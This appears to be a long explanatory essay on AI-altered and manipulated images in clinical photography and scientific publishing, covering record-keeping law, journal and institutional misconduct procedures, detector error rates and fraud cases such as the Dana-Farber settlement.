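Doctors also use ordinary photographs, for example to follow a healing wound or to decide whether a mole needs a closer look. Many of these come from phones, which typically combine several quick exposures, reduce noise, sharpen edges and adjust the colours before anybody sees the picture. Some camera apps also smooth skin, which can hide a rash.

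Even a uniform colour correction can mislead a doctor who compares two photographs. Suppose the inflamed skin around a wound has a red value of 200 on Monday. On Friday the inflammation is unchanged, but a red blanket fills part of the picture, and the phone compensates by multiplying every red value by 0.9. The skin now has a red value of 180, so the wound seems to be healing. A grey card in both pictures would reveal the error, because its red value would also fall by 10%. The card wouldn't help if the phone had processed the skin separately from the rest of the picture.

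Doctors judge whether a mole might be cancerous partly by its edge. An AI model that sharpens a blurred photograph may add an edge that the camera did not capture, so the safe response to a blurred photograph is to take another one.

A patient who sends a photograph from home may not know how the phone processed it. The messaging app may then shrink the picture and remove its metadata, so the hospital never receives the original file. Hospitals could ask patients to turn off filters, include a ruler and upload the file through a patient portal. The ruler must be real and unedited, as the AI-adjusted tape measure in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showed. When a decision depends on fine detail or exact colour, the doctor can use the photograph to judge how soon to see the patient and then diagnose in person.

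Hospital rules on photography tend to focus on privacy. Britain's General Medical Council says that recordings doctors make as part of a patient's care form part of the medical record and should be kept as securely as written notes. DICOM's *Add mechanism for handling sensitive images* (2025) notes that many hospitals restrict access to photographs of plastic surgery, abuse and certain parts of the body, or log that access differently. The proposal would let software label such pictures. Its sponsor submitted it in 2019, and the committee was still working on it in August 2025. The label would help control who opens a photograph, but it wouldn't show whether a phone had altered the image, for example by smoothing a bruise.

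### Fraud in insurance and court

Tordjman warned in the press release of "fraudulent litigation" if nobody could tell a fabricated fracture from a real one. Mirsky and colleagues had earlier imagined a person who stages an accident, adds a small bleed to their own brain scan and claims insurance. Desjardins said in about 2020 that nobody had yet carried out an attack aimed at medical images, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no confirmed public case of insurance or court fraud with an AI-altered scan. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because successful forgeries would stay hidden.

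The documented frauds used real images. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Scott Charmoli, a Wisconsin dentist, of health care fraud. He had broken patients' teeth with a drill, then sent insurers X-rays and photographs of the damage to justify expensive crowns. In 2005 Janis Jack, a federal judge in Texas, examined thousands of lawsuits over silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing in silica dust. The chest X-rays were real, but the readings were unreliable, and she concluded that doctors and lawyers had manufactured the diagnoses for money.

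Signing every one of those images would have made no difference. In Charmoli's case, the image accurately showed a broken tooth, and the lie was about who had broken it. An earlier X-ray of the same tooth would have been much better evidence than a signature.

Generative editing could make fraud easier, because a claimant would no longer need a drill or a cooperative doctor. The simplest defence is for the insurer or court to ignore the claimant's copy and ask the hospital to send the scan directly from its archive, with the access log and any earlier scans. They can also have a second doctor examine the claimant. These checks protect against someone who edits their own copy, but not against a corrupt employee with access to the archive.

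### What the law requires of an edited image

The main laws on health records and trial data regulate changes to records in general, so they apply to an AI edit just as they do to a changed blood pressure reading.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Most healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction, and record activity in the systems that hold it |
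| 21 CFR Part 11 (US) | Organisations that keep electronic records under FDA rules, including many trial records | Keep a secure, time-stamped trail of who created, changed or deleted a record, without obscuring earlier information |
| GDPR (EU, with a near-identical UK version) | Organisations that handle personal data | Keep the data accurate, and protect it from unauthorised processing and accidental loss or damage |
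| Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) | Sponsors and investigators of drug trials | Record and store trial information so that others can accurately report, interpret and verify it |

Under HIPAA, a hospital may denoise a scan if the enhancement is properly authorised, but secretly removing a tumour from the archived scan would be an improper alteration. HIPAA's safeguards also include an electronic means of confirming that nobody has improperly altered the data, which a DICOM signature could provide. This safeguard has long been classed as "addressable", so a hospital may document why it isn't reasonable and use a suitable alternative. In January 2025, the US health department proposed to remove most of that flexibility. HIPAA doesn't bind a patient who edits their own copy of a scan, but fraud law would apply if the patient used the copy to claim money.

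Part 11 is the clearest of the four about originals, because it prohibits changes that obscure the earlier record. Suppose a trial measures whether a drug shrinks tumours, and a technician uses AI to sharpen a scan before measuring the tumour in it. Saving the sharpened scan over the original would break the rule. If the technician instead saves it as a new file, and the system logs who made it and when, an inspector can measure the tumour in both versions. The sponsor still has to show that sharpening doesn't change the measured size, because the log makes the edit traceable but doesn't make the measurement accurate.

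In Europe, the GDPR's accuracy duty gives a hospital a reason to correct or label a misleading image in a patient's record. For clinical trials, the European Medicines Agency's guideline on computerised systems calls for an audit trail much like Part 11's, recording when electronic data are created and every later change. None of these rules requires the hospital to say that a change involved AI. The EU's AI Act has its own labelling duties, but they wouldn't show a doctor which part of a scan had changed.

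### Originals and labelled copies

Hospitals allow much heavier image processing than journals do, as long as the hospital keeps the original and labels the new version. Journals rely instead on limiting what an author may do to the image, and they do not always see the original.

A radiologist may use software that removes streaks caused by metal from a CT scan, because they can hide a tumour, and can open the untreated version if the result looks odd. An author who removed a streak from a blot would break the 2004 rule, even with a note in the legend. The journal's rule is stricter partly because its readers usually have only one version of the image.

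The clinical approach depends on somebody opening the original, but a busy radiologist may read only the clearer version. It also requires a useful original, and an accelerated MRI scan usually has no full-length version. The hospital could keep the raw measurements so that an expert could later make another reconstruction, but these are separate from the finished images in the archive.

Journals could adopt the clinical practice and keep their limits on editing. Each published data image would be a labelled copy, with a reference to the original file and a description of the processing. For scans, the DICOM fields already contain much of this information, but an author usually loses it by exporting the picture as a JPEG for a case report.

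Privacy makes it difficult to hand over the DICOM file instead. Eichelberg and colleagues note that the standard's instructions for removing patients' identities cover about 350 fields, and that some ultrasound machines write the patient's name into the picture itself. Removing that name changes the pixels and invalidates any signature on them. If the name is not in the picture, a hospital could delete it and leave the creator signature valid, because that signature must cover the pixels, the identifiers and the equipment details but needn't cover the patient's name. If the hospital also replaced the identifiers, as hospitals often do before sharing scans for research, the signature would fail, and the hospital would itself have to check the original and sign the anonymous copy.

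## Investigating a suspect image

When somebody questions a published image, the journal has to decide whether readers can still rely on the paper. The author's employer, usually a university or hospital, has to decide whether anyone committed misconduct. Only the journal can correct or retract the paper, but it has to rely on the employer to search the laboratory's computers and discipline staff. Serious cases usually need both, and *Cooperation & Liaison between Universities & Editors (CLUE)* (Wager, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that dealings between the two can be difficult.

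### From a reader's email to a retraction

Most publishers base their procedures on guidance from COPE or similar bodies. COPE last revised its relevant flowchart, *Inappropriate image manipulation in a published article*, in April 2024.

When a reader tells a journal that part of a blot's background looks painted, the editor thanks the reader, says the journal will investigate, and may ask another reviewer for a second opinion. If somebody has obviously edited part of the image, for example by cloning it, and the edit affects the paper's conclusions, the editor can consider retraction straight away. Otherwise the editor writes to the corresponding author, copying in the co-authors, explains the concern without accusing anyone, and decides what to do next based on the reply.

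| Author's reply | What the editor does |
|---|---|
| A satisfactory explanation | Apologises, or, if there was an honest error, corrects the paper (or retracts it if the error invalidates the conclusions) |
| An admission of manipulation | Retracts the paper, or considers a correction if the manipulation is very minor and most of the results still hold |
| An unsatisfactory answer | Decides whether the evidence is strong enough to retract or correct, and if not, asks the author's institution for help |
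| No reply | Looks for newer addresses, tries again, then writes to the institution |

COPE recommends that the journal publish an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about the doubts, while the institution investigates. If the institution doesn't answer, the editor can consider writing again every three to six months, and may eventually turn to a regulator or research funder. At the end, the editor reports the outcome to the reader who raised the concern.

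The flowchart has no separate step for requesting original files, but Elsevier's *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation* lets editors ask for source data, or data from repeat experiments, when they first contact the author. If the institution delays its verdict or never gives one, Elsevier wants editors to act on their own findings.

Asking for originals can decide a case, but it takes work. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals revoked acceptance of the manuscript in six of 12 cases that went to editors. In those six, the authors had not explained the problem satisfactorily or had not supplied the original data. Resolving an image duplication took about 14 emails on average, and up to 42 in complicated cases.

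### STM's three levels

COPE and Elsevier refer editors to a classification that STM's working group on image integrity released in December 2021. Pesquisa FAPESP's *War on Photoshop* describes the three levels in the September 2021 draft.

| Level | Example | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: small changes or duplications that don't affect the conclusions | An author adjusts the contrast to highlight a finding | Accept corrected images if the authors show that they acted in good faith and all co-authors agree | Publish a correction |
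| 2: significant changes to critical features | An author flips or moves bands in a blot | Notify the institution, and accept a corrected image if the authors can show it was a mistake | Retract and republish, or simply retract if there is no justification |
| 3: several altered images and an evident intention to mislead | An author edits or selects images so that they no longer represent the original data | Reject the manuscript unless the explanation is excellent, and inform the institution | Publish an expression of concern, with retraction possible later |

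In Science Editor's *Recommendations for Handling Image Integrity Issues* (2022), members of the group explained that the levels combine the type and severity of the problem, whether it was deliberate, and its effect on the main conclusions. Editors can depart from the levels, since a paper with many level 1 problems may deserve a harsher response than a paper with only one. Sowmya Swaminathan of Springer Nature said the effect on the research matters more than the author's intent. Bernd Pulverer of EMBO wanted an option between a correction and a full retraction.

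Mike Rossner, who co-wrote the 2004 rule on image editing, thought the levels were the wrong approach. In *Comments on STM "Recommendations for handling image integrity issues"* (Rossner, 2021), he argued that an editor starts the same way however bad the problem looks, by asking for the source data and checking whether the figure represents them accurately. If it doesn't, the editor asks whether the difference affects how readers interpret the result. Intent matters when an institution decides on misconduct, but an editor only has to decide whether to publish, correct or retract.

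Rossner's order suits generative edits better, because an editor often can't tell how severe such an edit is without the original. The suspicious patch on the blot would look the same in the published figure whether it covered a speck of dust or an unexplained band. If it covers dust, the conclusions stand and the edit belongs in level 1, but an edit that hides a band belongs in level 2 or 3.

STM discontinued the working group in March 2026, and its *Research integrity* page listed no successor in November. The recommendations are still online. The group was part of the STM Integrity Hub, a shared screening service that still operates. According to STM (2026), more than 50 publishers use the hub, which screens 200,000 papers a month with 20 tools and intercepts about 1,000 submissions a month for suspected paper mill activity. This screening doesn't replace a group that wrote guidance for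 editors. A real laboratory that alters one blot may leave none of the patterns that identify a paper mill. Nobody appears to be responsible for updating the classification, which is older than today's image-editing software.

### Should the editor warn the author first?

In its draft, STM told editors to inform authors before approaching their institution. Rossner objected that this could give authors time to hide data before the institution secured it. Elsevier makes an exception if there is strong evidence of substantial fabrication or falsification, and tells editors to contact the institution before the authors or at the same time. US misconduct rules similarly require an institution, whenever possible, to collect the records before or when it notifies the accused researcher.

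Generative AI strengthens Rossner's argument, because an author with a week's warning could generate an "original" to match the figure. But going to the employer first can harm an innocent author whose file would have settled the matter quickly. Elsevier's exception is a sensible compromise. A high score from an AI detector is not strong evidence of fabrication, so an editor with no other evidence should start by asking the author for the original file.

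### What counts as misconduct

Part 93 of eCFR's *Title 42* contains the main US rules on misconduct in health research. They apply to institutions that receive or apply for money from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research, excluding honest error and differences of opinion.

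The Federal Register (2024) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", which would cover a generated blot for an experiment that nobody ran. Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the research record is inaccurate. Erasing an unexplained band could meet this definition. Erasing a speck of dust breaks many journals' rules but probably isn't falsification.

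A false image isn't enough for a finding of misconduct. The institution must also show a significant departure from accepted practice in the field, and that the researcher acted in one of three ways:

- intentionally, with the aim of doing it
- knowingly, with awareness of doing it
- recklessly, with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

An allegation must be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

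An institution first assesses whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to pursue. It then has 90 days for an inquiry, which can't find anyone guilty. It has another 30 days to begin a full investigation and 180 days to complete it. These limits total about ten months, but institutions can take longer if they justify the delay. Institutions generally can't pursue misconduct more than six years old. But if a researcher published a false blot in 2017 and cited it in a grant application in 2023, an institution that received an allegation in 2026 could still investigate.

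The current version of these rules took effect on 1 January 2025. Institutions must follow it for allegations they receive on or after 1 January 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations*. On 14 August 2026, ORI released guidance on cases that involve generative AI. *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, from the consultancy Ankura, explains that the guidance creates no separate offence of AI misconduct and leaves the legal standard unchanged.

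The Central South University case shows that a Chinese institution can define research misconduct more broadly than the US does. Besides false data and figures, the university found improper authorship and a breach of research ethics rules. The US definition covers neither of these, though American institutions may punish both under their own policies. The Chinese university also announced its findings and penalties within days of the first newspaper report. An American institution would normally need months, partly because the accused researcher must have time to respond. This is one prominent case, and it may not be typical of China.

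### Proving that AI changed an image

Anyone on a committee can see that two copied bands match, but a newly generated band has no match. An editor can therefore rarely use COPE's quick route to retraction, which is for obvious edits. Instead, the editor has to raise the case with the author, and often with the institution as well.

A detector's score is a poor substitute for a visible match. In Gosselin's test, one detector flagged 46 of 48 generated blots but also 22 of 48 authentic ones, so a flag was only about twice as likely for a fake. Suppose that, before running this detector, a committee sees a 10% chance that a blot is fake:

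odds before the flag = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11

odds after the flag = 0.11 × (46/22) = 0.23

Odds of 0.23 correspond to a probability of about 19%, far short of "more likely than not". To get past 50%, the committee would need evidence more than nine times as likely to appear with a fake blot as with an authentic one.

Proof that somebody used AI would not by itself prove misconduct. A biologist might have used a denoiser that changed nothing important, or might not have known that the software had altered a band. NIH (2026) tells researchers to disclose their image-editing processes, but doesn't plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible research practices.

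Investigators can often avoid having to determine whether AI was used by comparing the figure with the laboratory's records, as the experts at Central South University did. The institution would still have to establish who made the edit and what they knew. Saved prompts, edit histories and emails between co-authors could help.

#### When the original is missing

The institution bears the burden of proof, but the US rules on missing records have changed. Under the earlier version, as FindLaw reproduces it, missing records could count as evidence of misconduct if a researcher had the opportunity to keep them and didn't. This required proof that the researcher had acted at least recklessly and departed significantly from accepted practice.

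The current rule lists two narrower situations. Destroying records is evidence of misconduct if the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Failing to provide records is evidence if the researcher claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. Neither situation covers a researcher who honestly reports that an old hard drive failed.

This protects people with bad luck or poor filing habits, but it also helps a forger who deletes the files soon after publication, before anyone complains. An institution may still have other evidence, such as copies on a shared instrument. The risk of deletion is a good reason for journals to collect originals before they publish.

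Journals can be stricter about missing files because they can revoke an acceptance, as the microbiology journals did, without having to prove misconduct. An editor can fairly refuse to publish a figure that nobody can verify, as long as the journal doesn't present the refusal as a finding of fraud.

#### Authors who didn't know

Spector-Bagdady, in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, warns that generative AI tools may increase unintentional fabrication and falsification. This could easily happen with images. A researcher might ask an editing tool to straighten a label, and the tool might redraw the whole blot. A student might tidy a figure before sending it to the professor, or a company that prepares figures for the laboratory might use AI without mentioning it.

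Whether such an author committed misconduct depends largely on what counts as a "known risk". A researcher who had never heard that these tools can change parts of a picture they weren't asked to edit probably made an honest error. If the head of the laboratory had warned the researcher about this problem, and the researcher still submitted the figure without comparing it with the original, a committee could reasonably call that reckless. Authors will find it harder to plead ignorance as more journals and universities publish warnings. The paper needs correcting in either case, because the false band misleads readers.

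#### Answering a false accusation

An accused author's best defence is the original file, with other exposures of the same membrane and a list of the processing steps. The author can also ask the editor to mark the suspicious area and, if the suspicion comes from a detector, to give its name, version, threshold and measured error rate on similar images in the same file format. An editor who can't supply the error rate has little basis for an accusation.

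If the original image file is gone, copies may survive in backups, a co-author's email or a student's thesis. Repeating the experiment can support the scientific claim, but it can't show that the suspect image was authentic.

Under US rules, the institution must give an accused researcher the evidence its committee relied on, transcripts of the witness interviews, and 30 days to comment on the draft report. It must give due consideration to credible evidence of honest error. If it does not find misconduct and the researcher asks for help, it must make all reasonable and practical efforts to restore the researcher's reputation. Until the final decision, only people who need to know should learn who is under investigation.

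That confidentiality doesn't bind a reader who posts an accusation online. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 publishing and integrity experts, points out that public accusations can damage authors whom investigators later clear. It also acknowledges that slow and opaque responses from publishers frustrate the people who find image problems. Faster private investigations would reduce the pressure to go public.

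*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports that its team initially marked 250 articles as suspicious and cleared only seven (2.8%) after contact with authors or editors or a closer look. But nearly all the image problems were overlaps that anyone can check, and accusations based on AI detectors could be wrong far more often.

### How often journals act

The same study provides some of the best recent evidence on enforcement. The team was reviewing treatments tested in animals after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The researchers began to doubt the papers because so many treatments seemed to work, yet none had succeeded in patients. They checked 608 articles by eye and with Imagetwin and found problems in 243, including image problems in 239.

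The team posted its findings on PubPeer and reported them to journals or publishers. By 30 July 2025, the 243 articles had the following notices:

| Notice | Articles | Share of 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 55 | 22.6% |
| Retraction | 19 | 7.8% |
| Expression of concern | 7 | 2.9% |
| "Under investigation" pop-up | 5 | 2.1% |
| None of these | 157 | 64.6% |

Corrections weren't always reliable. In nine of the 55 corrected articles, the team found new problems or old ones that the journal hadn't resolved. One journal replaced an image without telling readers and added a notice months later, after the team complained to the publisher.

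These figures make journals look somewhat slower than they are. The team posted its first comment in August 2023 and its last on the day of the final count, so some editors had almost no time to respond. In Bik's older set of 782 papers, about 60% received a notice, but that took roughly a decade. The haemorrhage articles also come from a single field with an unusually high rate of problems.

A low retraction rate can be acceptable, because a correction is the right outcome for many honest mistakes. Leaving an article with no notice is harder to defend, because readers of those 157 articles can't tell from the journal that anyone has questioned the images, and they may plan further animal experiments based on them.

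Journals retract papers over problems with images. Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha found in *Characterizing Problematic Images in Retracted Scientific Articles* that 8,002 of the 56,716 entries in the Retraction Watch Database in October 2024, about 14%, listed a reason for retraction that mentioned images. These figures don't show what share of bad images journals catch or how long that takes.

Good data on the time to retraction are scarce. One publisher told STM's interviewers, "There is no standard timeline." Clear plagiarism can take weeks to resolve, but a disputed case with several authors or an institutional investigation can take months or years. An editor who sends COPE's reminders to an unresponsive university every six months has waited two years by the fourth.

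Part of the delay comes from the amount of work. At 14 emails per case, the 243 haemorrhage articles would need about 3,400 emails. That average comes from manuscripts, and disputes over published papers may well take more. Some large publishers now have integrity teams of more than 100 people, but small ones often have no dedicated team. AI-altered images could make the backlog worse, because fewer cases will have an obvious duplicate to settle them quickly.

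### Dana-Farber's $15 million settlement

False images can also cost an institution a lot of money. On 16 December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced in *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations* that the Boston institute would pay $15 million to settle allegations about its NIH grants. The government relied on the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover money from people or organisations that obtain federal funds through false claims.

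Dana-Farber admitted that its researchers had used money from six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some papers used the same image for different experimental conditions, mice or time points. Others contained rotated, magnified or stretched images. Dana-Farber also admitted that a supervising researcher had not provided enough oversight. Another researcher had received four NIH grants after submitting applications that discussed a paper without disclosing the problems with its images.

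The government contended that Dana-Farber had falsely certified compliance with the terms of its grants, and the institute settled the claim. The settlement did not determine liability or find that any individual had committed misconduct. Dana-Farber received credit for cooperating, which included voluntarily disclosing further misconduct allegations.

Sholto David, who later found the first suspect blots in Thermo Fisher's catalogue, brought the case. Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) reports that he filed the claim in April 2024, about three months after first posting about the images. His allegations were a major reason the institute corrected or retracted dozens of papers. Under the Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, and David received $2.625 million, or 17.5% of the settlement.

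Such rewards could attract weak accusations as well as good ones, though an accuser gets nothing unless the government recovers money. The larger effect may be on institutions. A university that leaves image checks to journals now risks having to pay for false figures in its grant-funded research. Checking figures against the original files before applying for the next grant would cost far less than $15 million.
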